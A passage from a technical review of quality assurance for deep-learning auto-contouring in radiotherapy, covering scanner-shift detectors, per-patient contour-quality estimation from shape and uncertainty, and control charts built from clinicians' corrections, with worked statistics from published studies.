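These detectors measure changes in the scans, which may not make the contours any worse. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits supposedly split at random. The sixes were drawn at slightly different angles (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), which had no noticeable effect on accuracy. In the Canadian X-rays, Kore and colleagues detected the arrival of COVID-19, but the diagnostic model's AUC stayed about the same. Changing the kernel did not measurably worsen the performance of Jin and colleagues' heart models, so an alert for it would have been a false alarm in practice.

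The size of a shift can be a very poor guide to the harm it does. In *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of accuracy for nearly the same collections as in their first comparison. DSC fell by only 0.03 on MRI scans from other scanners, which the histogram had recognised every time, but by 0.32 on CT scans from other scanners, which most detectors had missed. Both models outlined small tumours or nodules, and the reference contours may have followed different rules in each collection, so the scanner may not account for the whole 0.32. There are also cases where a detected shift did coincide with harm. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* reports a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that was most sensitive to a change of X-ray manufacturer, and the model's AUC fell in every group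 of images that triggered the test.

Their answer is to score detectors by the harm they prevent. If $S_0$ is the model's average DSC on ordinary scans and $S(x,y)$ its DSC on an abnormal one, the expected performance drop is

$$\text{EPD} = \mathbb{E}\big[(S_0 - S(x,y))\cdot \mathbb{1}[x \text{ accepted}]\big],$$

averaged over all abnormal scans, with rejected scans counting as zero. Suppose a new scanner produces 100 scans, and the model loses 0.20 in DSC on ten of them and nothing on the rest. A detector that rejects the 90 harmless scans has found 90% of the shift, but its EPD is 0.02, the same as with no detector at all. One that rejects only the ten bad scans has an EPD of 0. On the CT scans from other scanners, the best detector reduced the drop only from 0.32 to 0.23.

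Woodland and colleagues counted a scan as out of distribution if the model contoured it poorly, with a DSC below 0.95, or below 0.80 when too few scans passed the stricter limit. Jin and colleagues first tested which changes harmed their models, then left kernel, slice thickness and field of view out of their detector. Leaving these out reduces needless alerts, but the choice holds only for the models and settings they tested.

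An alert can be useful even if it doesn't prove harm. Kore and colleagues propose using it to decide when to run a new accuracy test. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only the images that differ most from the reference set and checking the model on those. In their experiments, this gave a good estimate of accuracy with a hundredth to a thousandth of the labels. For a contouring model, an expert might outline the few most unusual scans instead of all the scans from a month. This would show whether the model contours those scans badly, but not how it performs on average.

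Soin and colleagues add that some alerts are justified even if the model remains accurate. When they mixed children's X-rays into the stream, their score fell much more than the model's accuracy did. They consider the alert appropriate because regulators don't usually clear such models for children. The same reasoning supports an alert for a planning CT from a scanner on which nobody has tested the contouring model.

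Recent work suggests that a detector's performance depends on which part of the image it examines. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, trained an nnU-Net to outline the prostate on MRI from one hospital, where its average DSC was 0.93. The average was 0.89 and 0.63 at two other hospitals, which both used a coil inside the rectum and a 1.5 tesla magnet. It was 0.18 at another hospital, which used the same kind of coil and a 3 tesla magnet. A rule based on the coil and magnet strength recorded in the scan header would have treated the hospitals with averages of 0.89 and 0.63 alike.

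A Mahalanobis distance based on the whole image also ranked patients within a hospital poorly, because it mostly captured the general look of that hospital's scans. When Joham and colleagues drew the model's outline on the image and used only the features inside it, the average excess error among accepted cases, compared with a perfect ranking, fell from 0.073 to 0.030.

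## Estimating contour quality for each patient without a reference contour

A detector that uses only the scan can't determine whether a particular contour is wrong. Software can assess this better if it also examines the contour, as Joham and colleagues did on prostate MRI. A new patient has no reference contour yet, so the software has to rely on indirect evidence of error, such as an implausible shape, high uncertainty in the contouring model's output or disagreement with a second model.

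### Predicting DSC from four measurements

Jin and colleagues built such a system for the nine heart structures in their robustness tests. It needs only the scan and the finished contour, so it could in principle monitor a commercial product whose inner workings are secret. It calculates four numbers for each patient and combines them into a predicted DSC.

One number describes the general appearance of the scan. It comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives scans with added noise and learns to restore the originals. The noise stops the network from simply copying its input, so it has to learn the usual structure of a chest scan. Its encoder reduces each scan to a list $z$ of 256 numbers, which the system compares with the lists $z_i$ of $n$ ordinary scans:

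$$X_{\text{appearance}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z\cdot z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}.$$

Each term is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and falls as they diverge. Contrast agent hardly changed this number, so Jin and colleagues added the two simple measurements described in the previous section, $X_{\text{intensity}}$ for heart brightness and $X_{\text{noise}}$ for image noise.

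The fourth number scores the shape of the outline. Jin and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on the physician's contours alone. It compresses an outline into a small set of numbers, each with a mean and a spread, and rebuilds the outline from them. Because its training included only normal hearts, it tends to turn even a badly wrong outline into a normal-looking heart. If the contouring model has left out the left atrium, for example, the rebuilt version will probably contain one. The shape score is the overlap between the model's outline $S$ and the rebuilt outline $\hat S$:

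$$X_{\text{shape}} = \mathrm{DSC}(S,\hat S).$$

A linear regression then predicts the true DSC:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{DSC}} = b_0 + b_1X_{\text{appearance}} + b_2X_{\text{intensity}} + b_3X_{\text{noise}} + b_4X_{\text{shape}}.$$

To make the result more stable, they fitted 100 such equations, each to a random sample of the training patients, and averaged the predictions. They did this separately for each of their 19 contouring models, using 120 patients for fitting and 61 for testing. The predicted DSC differed from the true one by 0.042 on average, and by 0.036 to 0.046 for individual models. The predictions correctly classified outlines as good (DSC above 0.4) or poor (DSC below 0.4) for 97% of patients.

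A cut-off of 0.4 is very lenient, because an outline with a DSC of 0.5 counts as good even though a clinician would have to redraw much of it. The 97% also depends on how many of the outlines were good. Of the 181 patients used for fitting and testing, 20 had contrast scans. If a contouring model failed only on those, a system that approved every outline would be right 89% of the time.

An average error of 0.04 is small compared with the losses of 0.19 to 0.47 that contrast agent caused in the convolutional models. But it is larger than the loss of 0.03 expected from Huang and colleagues' slope when slices change from 3 to 4 mm, so the system could easily miss such a loss in one patient. Jin and colleagues suggest also averaging the predictions for the latest 50 patients. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, that average would have a standard error of about 0.007. However, a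 new kernel could shift every prediction in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that error.

### Which measurements do the work

The table shows how strongly each measurement correlated with the true DSC for one convolutional model and for the transformer.

| Measurement | Scans compared | Convolutional model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | All | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Heart brightness | Ordinary and contrast | -0.95 | -0.19 |
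| Noise | Ordinary and noisy | -0.87 | 0.02 |
| Shape | All | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The correlations for brightness and noise are higher than they would be in a clinic, because each was calculated on ordinary scans mixed with one kind of abnormal scan. If the model fails on contrast scans, any measurement that separates them from ordinary scans will correlate strongly with DSC. The correlation for shape was 0.95 across all the kinds of scan together.

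Shape also accounts for most of the system's accuracy, since a regression on shape alone had an average error of 0.045, compared with 0.042 for all four measurements. The journal version, *A quality assurance framework for routine monitoring* (2024), also reports a lower error for the combination. The difference was consistent across the 19 models, but 0.003 in DSC is too small to affect a decision about one patient. A convolutional network that predicted DSC directly from the scan and outline did much worse, with an error of 0.096. It may have been trained on too few patients, since Jin and colleagues cite a similar network with an error of 0.03 on other data.

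The test was also easier than a real change of scanner, because the training data already contained every kind of shift in the test: contrast agent, metal, unusual anatomy, patients lying face down and added noise. For example, the regression had learned from failed outlines on contrast scans before it predicted scores for similar ones. A harder test would leave all the contrast patients out of the fitting and then predict their scores.

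An unfamiliar change could even make the system predict too high a DSC. The correlations suggest that the regression gives heart brightness a negative weight. If so, an unusually dark heart would raise the predicted DSC. As in the robustness tests, the system received only a cube placed with the help of manual contours. In a clinic, a misplaced cube could affect all four measurements.

### What a shape check can miss

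A shape check suits the heart because its parts are arranged in much the same way in everyone. Jin and colleagues warn that the method may fail for tumours, which have no standard shape. It can also miss small errors in organs at risk. For example, a parotid outline that stops 1 mm short on the side facing the tumour still looks like a normal parotid.

Some newer checks use the CT as well as the outline. *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy* (2026) calls shape-only methods insufficient for judging whether an outline suits a particular patient. It compares a variational autoencoder with a diffusion model, which builds an outline step by step from noise, using the CT as a guide. Places where this outline differs from the submitted one may contain errors.

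In *Quality assurance of organs-at-risk delineation in radiotherapy*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used an image network to extract features from the part of each CT slice inside the contour, then trained a classifier on good contours only. The classifier draws a boundary around the features of good contours and flags anything outside it, so it doesn't need examples of every possible mistake. They tested it on AccuContour's contours of five chest organs in 12 patients. It caught 94 to 98% of the poor contours, depending on the organ, and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the good ones.

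These figures are hard to apply because Zhao and colleagues defined "poor" relative to AccuContour's own average scores, so a flagged contour might still be acceptable for treatment. The published rule also probably has its plus and minus signs reversed. As printed, a good contour must beat the average by a full standard deviation on three measures, yet only 12 to 16% of contours counted as poor.

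They also shifted, enlarged and shrank good contours to create 2,634 artificial errors. Such tests cover many sizes of error, but Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues warn in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) that the tests can give too much weight to mistakes a real model would never make.

### Uncertainty from the contouring model

The contouring model itself provides another clue, because it calculates a probability $p$ that each voxel belongs to an organ. Entropy converts this probability into a measure of uncertainty:

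$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The binary entropy is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, 0.47 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.08 when $p$ is 0.99. Plotting it for every voxel gives an uncertainty map.

A single run can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so researchers often compare several runs. In training, a technique called dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which stops the network from depending too heavily on a few of them. Software normally turns dropout off afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and processes the same scan many times, with different units missing each time. van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, used 50 runs. If run $t$ of $T$ gives a voxel the probability $p_t$, the average is

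$$\bar p=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t.$$

The entropy of this average, $H(\bar p)$, is the predictive entropy. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate runs gives the mutual information:

$$\mathrm{MI}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t).$$

Suppose one voxel has a probability of 0.5 in every run, while another has 0.99 in half the runs and 0.01 in the other half. Both have an average probability of 0.5 and a predictive entropy of 1, but the mutual information is 0 for the first and 0.92 for the second. In theory, a blurred border makes the probabilities similarly uncertain in every run, whereas a lack of similar training scans makes the runs disagree, so mutual information should be better than predictive entropy at detecting unfamiliar scans.

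Entropy located contour errors better than mutual information in a comparison of uncertainty measures on head and neck scans. van Aalst, Maruccio and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of uncertainty quantification methods for deep learning auto-segmentation*, trained an nnU-Net on 19 organs at risk and tested it on ten patients. They found that Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble (several separately trained copies of the model) and test-time augmentation (slightly altered copies of the scan) were about equally reliable. The choice of measure mattered more. The overlap between uncertain voxels and actual errors was 0.45 to 0.46 with entropy but only 0.35 to 0.40 with mutual information. Even with entropy, the uncertain region matched the errors only partly. One likely reason is that voxels along a border tend to be uncertain even when the outline is right.

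### The metal-artefact experiment

Van Aalst also tested whether uncertainty could identify patients unlike those in the training data, as described in a congress report by ESTRO (2025), the European radiotherapy society. The Groningen group had found that its nnU-Net contoured the oral cavity worse in patients with metal artefacts, with a surface Dice of 0.78 compared with 0.83 in those without. To find out whether the training data were responsible, the researchers trained a baseline model on 730 patients, 44% of whom had metal artefacts, and a second model on 730 patients without artefacts. They tested both models on the same 20 patients, ten with artefacts and ten without, and counted the voxels with an entropy above 0.3 under Monte Carlo dropout.

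| Training data | Surface Dice, no metal | Surface Dice, metal | AUC for identifying metal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% with metal | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| No metal | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Metal lowered the surface Dice by 0.06 in the baseline model and by 0.14 in the model trained without metal scans. This fits the idea that missing training examples caused much of the extra drop. The baseline model's drop suggests that metal makes contouring harder even for a model trained on such scans, perhaps because streaks hide the edges of organs.

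The results for patients without metal are harder to explain. The model trained without metal scored 0.05 lower on them than the baseline model, even though it had trained on 730 such patients and the baseline on only about 409. Both models contoured the same patients, so the choice of patients can't explain the difference. Two training runs may differ by that much by chance, in which case chance could also explain part of the extra loss on metal scans.

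The AUC values measure how well uncertainty separated scans with metal from scans without it, not how well it separated good contours from bad ones, which is what a reviewer needs to know. With ten patients in each group, the AUCs have standard errors of roughly 0.1 and 0.08, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.89 could easily be due to chance. Metal is also a population shift, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a new scanner or kernel.

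van Aalst (2024), in *Reliability of Uncertainty for Assessing the generalisability of Deep Learning Segmentation*, had earlier also withheld patients with a bite block or a bolus, a layer of tissue-like material placed on the skin. Uncertainty identified the withheld groups best when the visibility or shape of the organs had changed. A slightly smoother kernel changes neither very much, so uncertainty may be less sensitive to it.

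Van Lente and colleagues tested a very large change in image acquisition. They trained a network to outline the prostate, bladder and rectum on one type of MRI and applied it to another type with different contrast. The prostate's DSC fell from 0.86 to 0.65, and average mutual information separated the two groups of scans perfectly. However, the unfamiliar scans came from ten healthy volunteers, whose anatomy also differed from the patients'. A rule that checks the scan header could probably have caught this mismatch without any uncertainty calculation.

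### Agreement with another model

A department without access to the internal workings of its contouring product can run a second model on the same scan and compare the outlines. The triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance, introduced earlier, implies that at least one outline is at least half as far from the reference contour as the two outlines are from each other. If the two outlines have a DSC of 0.80 with each other, then for any reference contour, at least one of them has a DSC of 0.91 or lower. Agreement between the outlines doesn't guarantee that either is accurate, because both models can make the same mistake.

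Zenk and colleagues compared methods of detecting failures on several public collections of CT and MRI scans, including heart scans from manufacturers missing from the training data. The most consistent method, also one of the simplest, was to train five copies of a model, calculate the DSC between every pair of their outlines, and average the ten results. A low average indicated a likely failure.

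*IMPACT-Seg* (2026) compared several warning signals on external CT and MRI datasets, counting a contour as a failure if its DSC was below 0.7. The AUC values below are for its 3D network.

| Warning signal | CT | MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy from one network | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Small volume of the outline | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement with a network of another design | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Disagreement among five copies | 0.94 | 0.92 |

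Ranking the outlines from smallest to largest worked better than using the entropy of a single network. This isn't surprising, because a given error lowers DSC more in a small organ, and an incomplete outline is also small. Disagreement among copies of the network remained a good signal when the researchers compared only structures of similar size. But some of the failures were probably ribs or vertebrae labelled with the wrong number. Such mistakes matter less in radiotherapy, and models may easily disagree about them.

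*Reverse Classification Accuracy* (Valindria et al., 2017) describes a way to check an outline without a second contouring model. The software treats the new scan's outline as correct, builds a simple contouring tool from that single example, and runs the tool on older scans that have expert contours. The highest DSC on any of those scans becomes the estimate for the new outline, because a tool built from a good outline should work on at least one similar patient. According to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), the most accurate versions of the method included one that simply warps the new scan's outline onto each older scan.

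A change of scanner could cause false alarms with this method. If the older scans all come from the previous scanner, the tool may fail on them because the images differ, even when the new contour is correct. The false alarms would continue until the department had expert contours on some scans from the new scanner.

### What clinicians do with an uncertainty map

An uncertainty map could help clinicians find errors faster, but it could also discourage them from checking the areas it marks as certain. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*, tested its effect on four experienced oncologists in Lund. Each corrected a model's prostate and rectum outlines on MRI scans of 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the original outlines again with a coloured map showing how much the outputs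 of ten copies of the model differed at each voxel.

With the map, the oncologists changed about half as many prostate voxels in the areas of lowest uncertainty. Three of them worked faster, saving between 0.7 and 2 minutes per patient, or 14 to 33%. The fourth gave an estimate of seven minutes both with and without the map. The number of voxels they changed in the rectum showed no clear trend. As a group, they were slightly less confident in their final prostate contours when they had the map. The oncologist whose confidence ratings changed most was the one who said the map had not helped.

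The study had no independent reference, so its results can't show whether the contours became better or worse. The map saved time without harm if the skipped edits were only small matters of taste, but it strengthened the automation bias described earlier if some of them would have fixed real errors. Rogowski and colleagues also point out that the session with the map always came second. The oncologists may have been faster because they had already contoured the same patients, and the study didn't measure how much their edits vary between sessions.

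The model was also performing well on familiar images. The oncologists' corrected outlines had a median DSC of 0.97 to 0.99 with the originals, so there was little to correct. One participant worried that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas. This hesitation would be most dangerous after a scanner change, if the model made new errors without reporting higher uncertainty.

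Software can also use uncertainty to reject whole outlines, but this may create a lot of extra work. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) used uncertainty to find failures in outlines of the hippocampus. The method rejected 35% of outlines with entropy and about 26% with variance or mutual information. Whether that saves time depends on how long a clinician takes to review a rejected outline compared with drawing a new one.

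### When the model is confidently wrong

All uncertainty methods have trouble detecting errors that the model rates as highly probable. The network calculates its probabilities from scores that reflect patterns in the training data, and an unfamiliar scan can still produce extreme scores. *IMPACT-Seg* found that both of its networks were overconfident.

Temperature scaling can make the probabilities more realistic. If $s$ is the difference between a voxel's scores for organ and background, the adjusted probability is

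$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}},$$

where $T$ is now the temperature, a constant chosen on past scans. A score difference of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when $T$ is 1 and 0.88 when $T$ is 2. Brioso, Mondo and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net*, used this method on a model that outlines the spleen and lymph nodes as treatment targets. It halved the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, from 0.062 to 0.031, while the DSC stayed at 0.838.

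With one network and one structure, however, temperature scaling does not change which voxels are the least certain. A reviewer who checks only the most uncertain 5% will miss a confident error outside that 5%, with or without scaling. A temperature chosen on scans from the old scanner may also be wrong for the new one. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory*, the chest study mentioned earlier, reports that its model's built-in uncertainty estimates remained well calibrated at a hospital that had supplied no training data. But the study excluded scans with severe artefacts, which are among the cases where a warning would be most useful.

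Missing tissue is particularly hard to detect. Many methods average the uncertainty inside the model's outline, so they ignore tissue the outline leaves out. If the model contours the clearly visible half of a gland and confidently labels the other half as background, the average uncertainty can still be low. If it misses the organ completely, there is nothing to average. *IMPACT-Seg* had to exclude 75 such failures from the evaluation of one network and 88 from that of the other. Comparing several models doesn't help if they all miss the organ, because their outputs then match perfectly.

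Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, found a striking example in records from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Two programs had sorted 3,968 automatic outlines into those that needed review and those that could pass. In 1,167 cases the outline was empty, although the reference contour was not. Both programs passed every one of them, and these empty outlines made up about 76% of everything they passed. (The records included early stages of the contouring model's training, so a finished model would probably produce far fewer.)

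The failure came from how the researchers had defined an error. Their rules compared the dose inside the model's outline with the dose inside the reference contour. An empty outline has no dose to compare, so it triggered no error and counted as low risk. Moon and colleagues reproduced the problem on a public dataset with a new classifier, which had a respectable AUC of 0.83 but passed all 544 empty outlines. A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem in their validation data, because every threshold that passed any outlines passed some empty ones.

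A rule that sent every empty contour to a person for review caught all 544 and left the other decisions unchanged. A clinician who checks every contour would probably notice that an organ had no contour. But if a department used such a program to decide which contours need checking, the empty ones might reach planning without anyone looking at them.

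## Tracking clinicians' corrections over time with control charts

Before a treatment plan is approved, a clinician checks the model's contours and corrects some of them. The department then has the model's contour and the approved contour for each organ, and the difference between them shows how much the clinician corrected. A review by Claessens and colleagues, cited by De Biase and colleagues, distinguishes checks on one patient's contours from routine checks on a model's output over time. Corrections suit routine checks because staff already make them.

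### What a correction measures

For patient $t$, let $M_t$ be the model's outline of an organ and $A_t$ the approved one. The running measure is

$$x_t = \mathrm{DSC}(M_t, A_t),$$

or another score for the same pair. A control chart plots these values in order, with a centre line at the usual value and a limit on either side. Medical physicists already use such charts for treatment machines, as in *Preliminary Retrospective Analysis of Daily Tomotherapy Output Constancy Checks*. Mehrens, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical process control to monitor use of a web‐based autoplanning tool*, applied them to automatically generated treatment plans.

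Scores against edited contours are usually higher than scores against manual ones, so a department can't use its commissioning results as the centre line. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, tested a rectal cancer model in Beijing. Its average DSC for organs at risk was 0.80 against the manual contours of 50 patients treated before the hospital introduced it, and 0.88 for 50 later patients whose clinicians had started from its contours. At Guy's and St Thomas' in London, Markou, Butterworth and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance and Consistency of a Deep-Learning Pelvic Auto-Segmentation Model*, found a similar increase. The median DSC for the sigmoid colon was 0.73 against manual contours, and 0.89 and 0.85 against edited contours in two later groups. They attribute most of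 the increase to the switch from manual to edited contours as the reference.

The size of a correction also depends on who makes it. In *Impact of uncertainty prediction on manual editing of rectal cancer CTV auto-segmentations* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians edited outlines for the same ten patients twice, two months apart. The median volume they redrew fell from 3.0 to 1.1 cm³, although the outlines had not changed. In interviews, workload, mood, memory and a tendency to stay close to the existing outline came up as influences. On a control chart, this drop would have looked like an improvement in the model.

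Some corrections reflect disagreement among staff. *Comparison of the use of a clinically implemented deep learning segmentation model* (Bakx, van der Sangen and colleagues, 2024) followed 60 breast cancer patients at Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven. Most edits to the oesophagus changed its length, but staff made it longer in some patients and shorter in others. Such edits add scatter to the chart, which makes a real change harder to see.

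### The system at Catharina Hospital

The same hospital later built the monitoring system described by van Acht and colleagues. Its planning software automatically exports the contours as soon as the model finishes and again after the oncologist approves the plan. Both files list contour points in the same coordinates, so a program can compare them without the CT, and the data take up only about 3 MB per patient. The program calculates DSC, surface Dice with a 3 mm tolerance, HD95 and added path length for every organ and target.

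The limits are calculated from these routine scores. If an organ's scores follow a normal distribution, the centre line is their average and the limits lie two standard deviations on either side. Three standard deviations is more usual, but van Acht and colleagues wanted a more sensitive chart. For other organs, they use the median as the centre line and the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles as the limits, which exclude the same share of scores.

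They set limits for any organ with more than ten contours, but acknowledge published advice that reliable limits for single measurements require about 300 of them. With only ten or so contours, the lower percentile is roughly the worst score so far.

Three rules trigger an alarm. They are adapted from the Nelson rules, a set of eight tests for control charts published in 1984.

| Purpose | Original rule | Version used in Eindhoven |
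|---|---|---|
| Find outliers | One point outside the limits | The same, on at least three of the four measures |
| Find a shift | Nine points in a row on one side of the centre line | The same, on at least one measure, with a tolerance of 0.5% around the line |
| Find a drift | Six points in a row rising or falling | The same, on at least one measure |

Staff then investigate each alarm by hand.

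### Six months of alarms

In the six months after logging began on 28 August 2024, the system collected 545 pairs of files with 3,093 contours of organs and targets. It flagged 93 contours (3.0%) as outliers, 88 because clinicians had changed them more than usual and five because they had changed them less. Twelve of the 93 were human errors, which a later abstract describes as labelling errors. The review also found five patients with unusual anatomy, such as air-filled bowel close to the lungs, whose scans the hospital kept for possible retraining.

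The overall outlier rate of 3.0% is a poor measure of the model's quality, because the limits come from the hospital's own scores and a few percent of contours will fall outside them whether the model is good or bad. The timing of the outliers is more informative. After the hospital upgraded its planning software and contouring model together in week 15, heart outliers became rarer and humerus outliers more common.

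The system also reported 16 shifts and one drift, a run of seven increases in the added path length of the brainstem that had no lasting effect. Twelve of the shifts were temporary. The other four were in the humerus after the upgrade, where the moving average went outside the control limits and stayed there.

The journal article links the humerus problem only to the model upgrade, but van Acht and colleagues report in a 2026 conference abstract that the cause was the new model version in combination with a new CT scanner. This is a rare documented case of a scanner change contributing to a contouring failure in a working clinic. The new version had passed commissioning, and neither the commissioning tests nor the control chart had shown that the scanner was a cause.

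The failure was severe enough that clinicians had to redraw most of the outline in at least a quarter of the 67 humerus cases. They accepted 39% of the outlines unchanged, so the upper quartile of DSC was 1.00, but the interquartile range was 0.58, which puts the lower quartile at about 0.42.

A failure this large can also distort the control limits if the failed contours are used to calculate them. If the program had used all 67 contours, the lower limit for DSC would have been close to zero, and no moving average could have fallen below it. The limits must therefore have come mostly from the earlier, better contours. A department that starts monitoring after a scanner change has no such baseline, so the poor contours will fall within its limits.

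Clinicians noticed the humerus problem at about the same time as the system flagged it, which supports the alarm but doesn't show that the chart was faster than they were. Van Acht and colleagues did not measure sensitivity or specificity, so we don't know how many real changes the system missed. RaySearch, which makes the planning software, gave van Acht a research grant.

### How many alarms chance would produce

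Independent scores have an even chance of falling on either side of their median. The probability that nine given scores in a row all fall on the same side is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 = \frac{1}{256}.$$

Because overlapping runs are not separate events, a chart produces its first false alarm after 511 contours on average. False alarms are rare for one organ but add up over many. Across 3,093 contours, chance alone would produce about six false alarms if the four measures always moved together and about 24 if they were independent.

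The true number is probably lower, because an organ whose contours clinicians usually leave unedited is very unlikely to produce such a run. Only 1,417 of the contours belonged to organs and targets with a median DSC below 1. Chance would produce 3 to 11 false alarms among these, and the tolerance around the centre line would reduce this slightly. The system reported 12 temporary shifts, so chance could account for many of them. Others may reflect temporary changes, such as which clinicians were on duty.

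Chance could also explain the single drift. Any given run of six scores will steadily rise or fall by chance with probability $2/6! = 1/360$, so an occasional case can be expected among thousands of contours.

### When clinicians accept nearly everything

A chart of corrections has little to plot when clinicians rarely correct anything. These are some of the Eindhoven results:

| Structure | Contours | Accepted unchanged | Median DSC |
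|---|---|---|---|
| Right femoral head | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Left lens | 52 | 92% | 1.00 |
| Spinal canal (one of two protocols) | 45 | 91% | 1.00 |
| Left femoral head | 10 | 90% | 1.00 |
| Right lung | 463 | 84% | 1.00 |
| Heart | 437 | 7% | 0.97 |
| Brainstem | 53 | 2% | 0.89 |

For the spinal canal, the centre line is at the highest possible score, so only nine consecutive edited contours can trigger the nine-in-a-row rule. If a new scanner made the model so much worse that clinicians edited half of its spinal canals instead of 9%, a run of nine would still take about 1,000 contours on average, or 11 years at this hospital's rate. The outlier rule could flag a single large edit much sooner, but it would miss a rise in small ones.

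Counting the edited contours would work better. Clinicians changed four of the 45 spinal canal contours. At that rate, the probability of their changing 12 or more of the next 45 would be below one in 1,000.

Clinicians may leave an imperfect contour unchanged because of their hospital's instructions as well as automation bias. Catharina Hospital had told its staff not to spend much time on edits known to have no clinical effect.

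### Corrections that change the dose

Corrections of the same size count equally on a geometric chart, whether they are beside the tumour or far from it. In *A geometry and dose-volume based performance monitoring of artificial intelligence models*, De Kerf, Claessens and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish between these corrections in 50 prostate cancer patients in Antwerp. Each patient had five high-dose treatment sessions, for which a RayStation model had outlined the bladder and the anorectum (the rectum and anal canal).

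They first restricted surface Dice to the slices within 2 cm of the target. For the anorectum, the average was 0.98 over the whole organ but 0.93 near the target. They then took the approved plan and calculated the dose inside both the model's outline and the corrected one. Keeping the plan fixed ensures that any difference comes from the contour. The two measures together sort the corrections into four groups:

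| | Dose differs by less than 1 Gy | Dose differs by more than 1 Gy |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual local surface Dice** | Little to correct | Small correction that matters |
| **Low local surface Dice** (over one standard deviation below average) | Large correction with little effect on dose | Large correction that matters |

Whether a patient exceeds the 1 Gy threshold can depend on the dose measure. For the anorectum, the dose to the hottest 1 cm³ differed by 0.9 Gy on average, but the dose to the hottest 2 cm³ differed by 1.3 Gy, so a typical patient could exceed the threshold on the second measure. De Kerf and colleagues found the dose to the hottest 0.03 cm³ too insensitive, because an outline can shift within an evenly irradiated region without changing that dose.

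They built their system to select patients for retraining, but the dose difference could also be plotted on a control chart. A limit of 1 Gy rests on a clinical judgement, so it doesn't loosen when the model gets worse. However, an error the clinician overlooks is present in both outlines and produces no difference in dose. The ceiling problem also remains, since nobody edited a femoral head in any of the 50 patients.

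Checking the dose can also show which geometric alarms are harmless. *Continuous Monitoring of AI-Based OAR Segmentation in Head-and-Neck Radiotherapy* (Holm, Hjelt and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at Aarhus University Hospital, where clinicians correct the model's outlines for every head and neck patient. For most organs, fewer than 2% of contours were outliers, but the rate was about 20% for the thin muscles that constrict the throat. Holm and colleagues found almost no average change in dose, even for those muscles. They attribute the high outlier rate mainly to the difficulty of correcting a structure that is thin compared with a voxel.

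### How long detection takes

The nine-in-a-row rule needs at least nine contours, and usually more. If a change worsens an organ's scores so that a share $p$ of them falls on the bad side of the old median, the average number of contours before an alarm is

$$N = \frac{p^{-9}-1}{1-p}.$$

For normally distributed scores, $p$ is 0.69 after a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.84 after one and 0.98 after two. The table converts $N$ into time, using the number of contours collected in Eindhoven in six months.

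| Shift (standard deviations) | Contours needed | Heart (437) | Humerus (67) | Left femoral head (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86 | 5 weeks | 34 weeks | Over 4 years |
| 1 | 24 | 10 days | 9 weeks | 14 months |
| 2 | 10 | 4 days | 4 weeks | 6 months |

These times are counted from when every patient is affected, and each score is available only after plan approval. For a rarely treated site, most patients in the first year could therefore start treatment before the chart gave any warning.

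Averages can reveal small shifts sooner than single scores if their limits are set correctly. The Eindhoven chart plots the average score of the 30 contours nearest in time but compares it with the limits for single contours. An average of 30 independent scores varies only 18% as much as a single score, so it has to move by about two standard deviations of the single scores to leave those limits. The average for a given patient also can't be calculated until the next 15 contours are collected, which takes about six weeks for the humerus.

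An exponentially weighted average, like the one used on the Texas prostate records, relies only on past patients. Suppose the newest score has a weight of 0.1 and the limits are set for one false alarm in about 500 contours. The average then detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 contours and a shift of half a standard deviation after about 31. At almost the same false-alarm rate, the nine-in-a-row rule needs 24 contours for the larger shift and 86 for the smaller. These figures again assume normally distributed scores, which few organs in Eindhoven had.

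Van Acht and colleagues suggest monitoring several hospitals together. This would provide more contours of rarely contoured organs and could quickly expose a faulty model update. It would be less useful for detecting the effect of a new scanner at one hospital, because data from the unaffected hospitals would dilute the change.

### Splitting the chart by scanner or protocol

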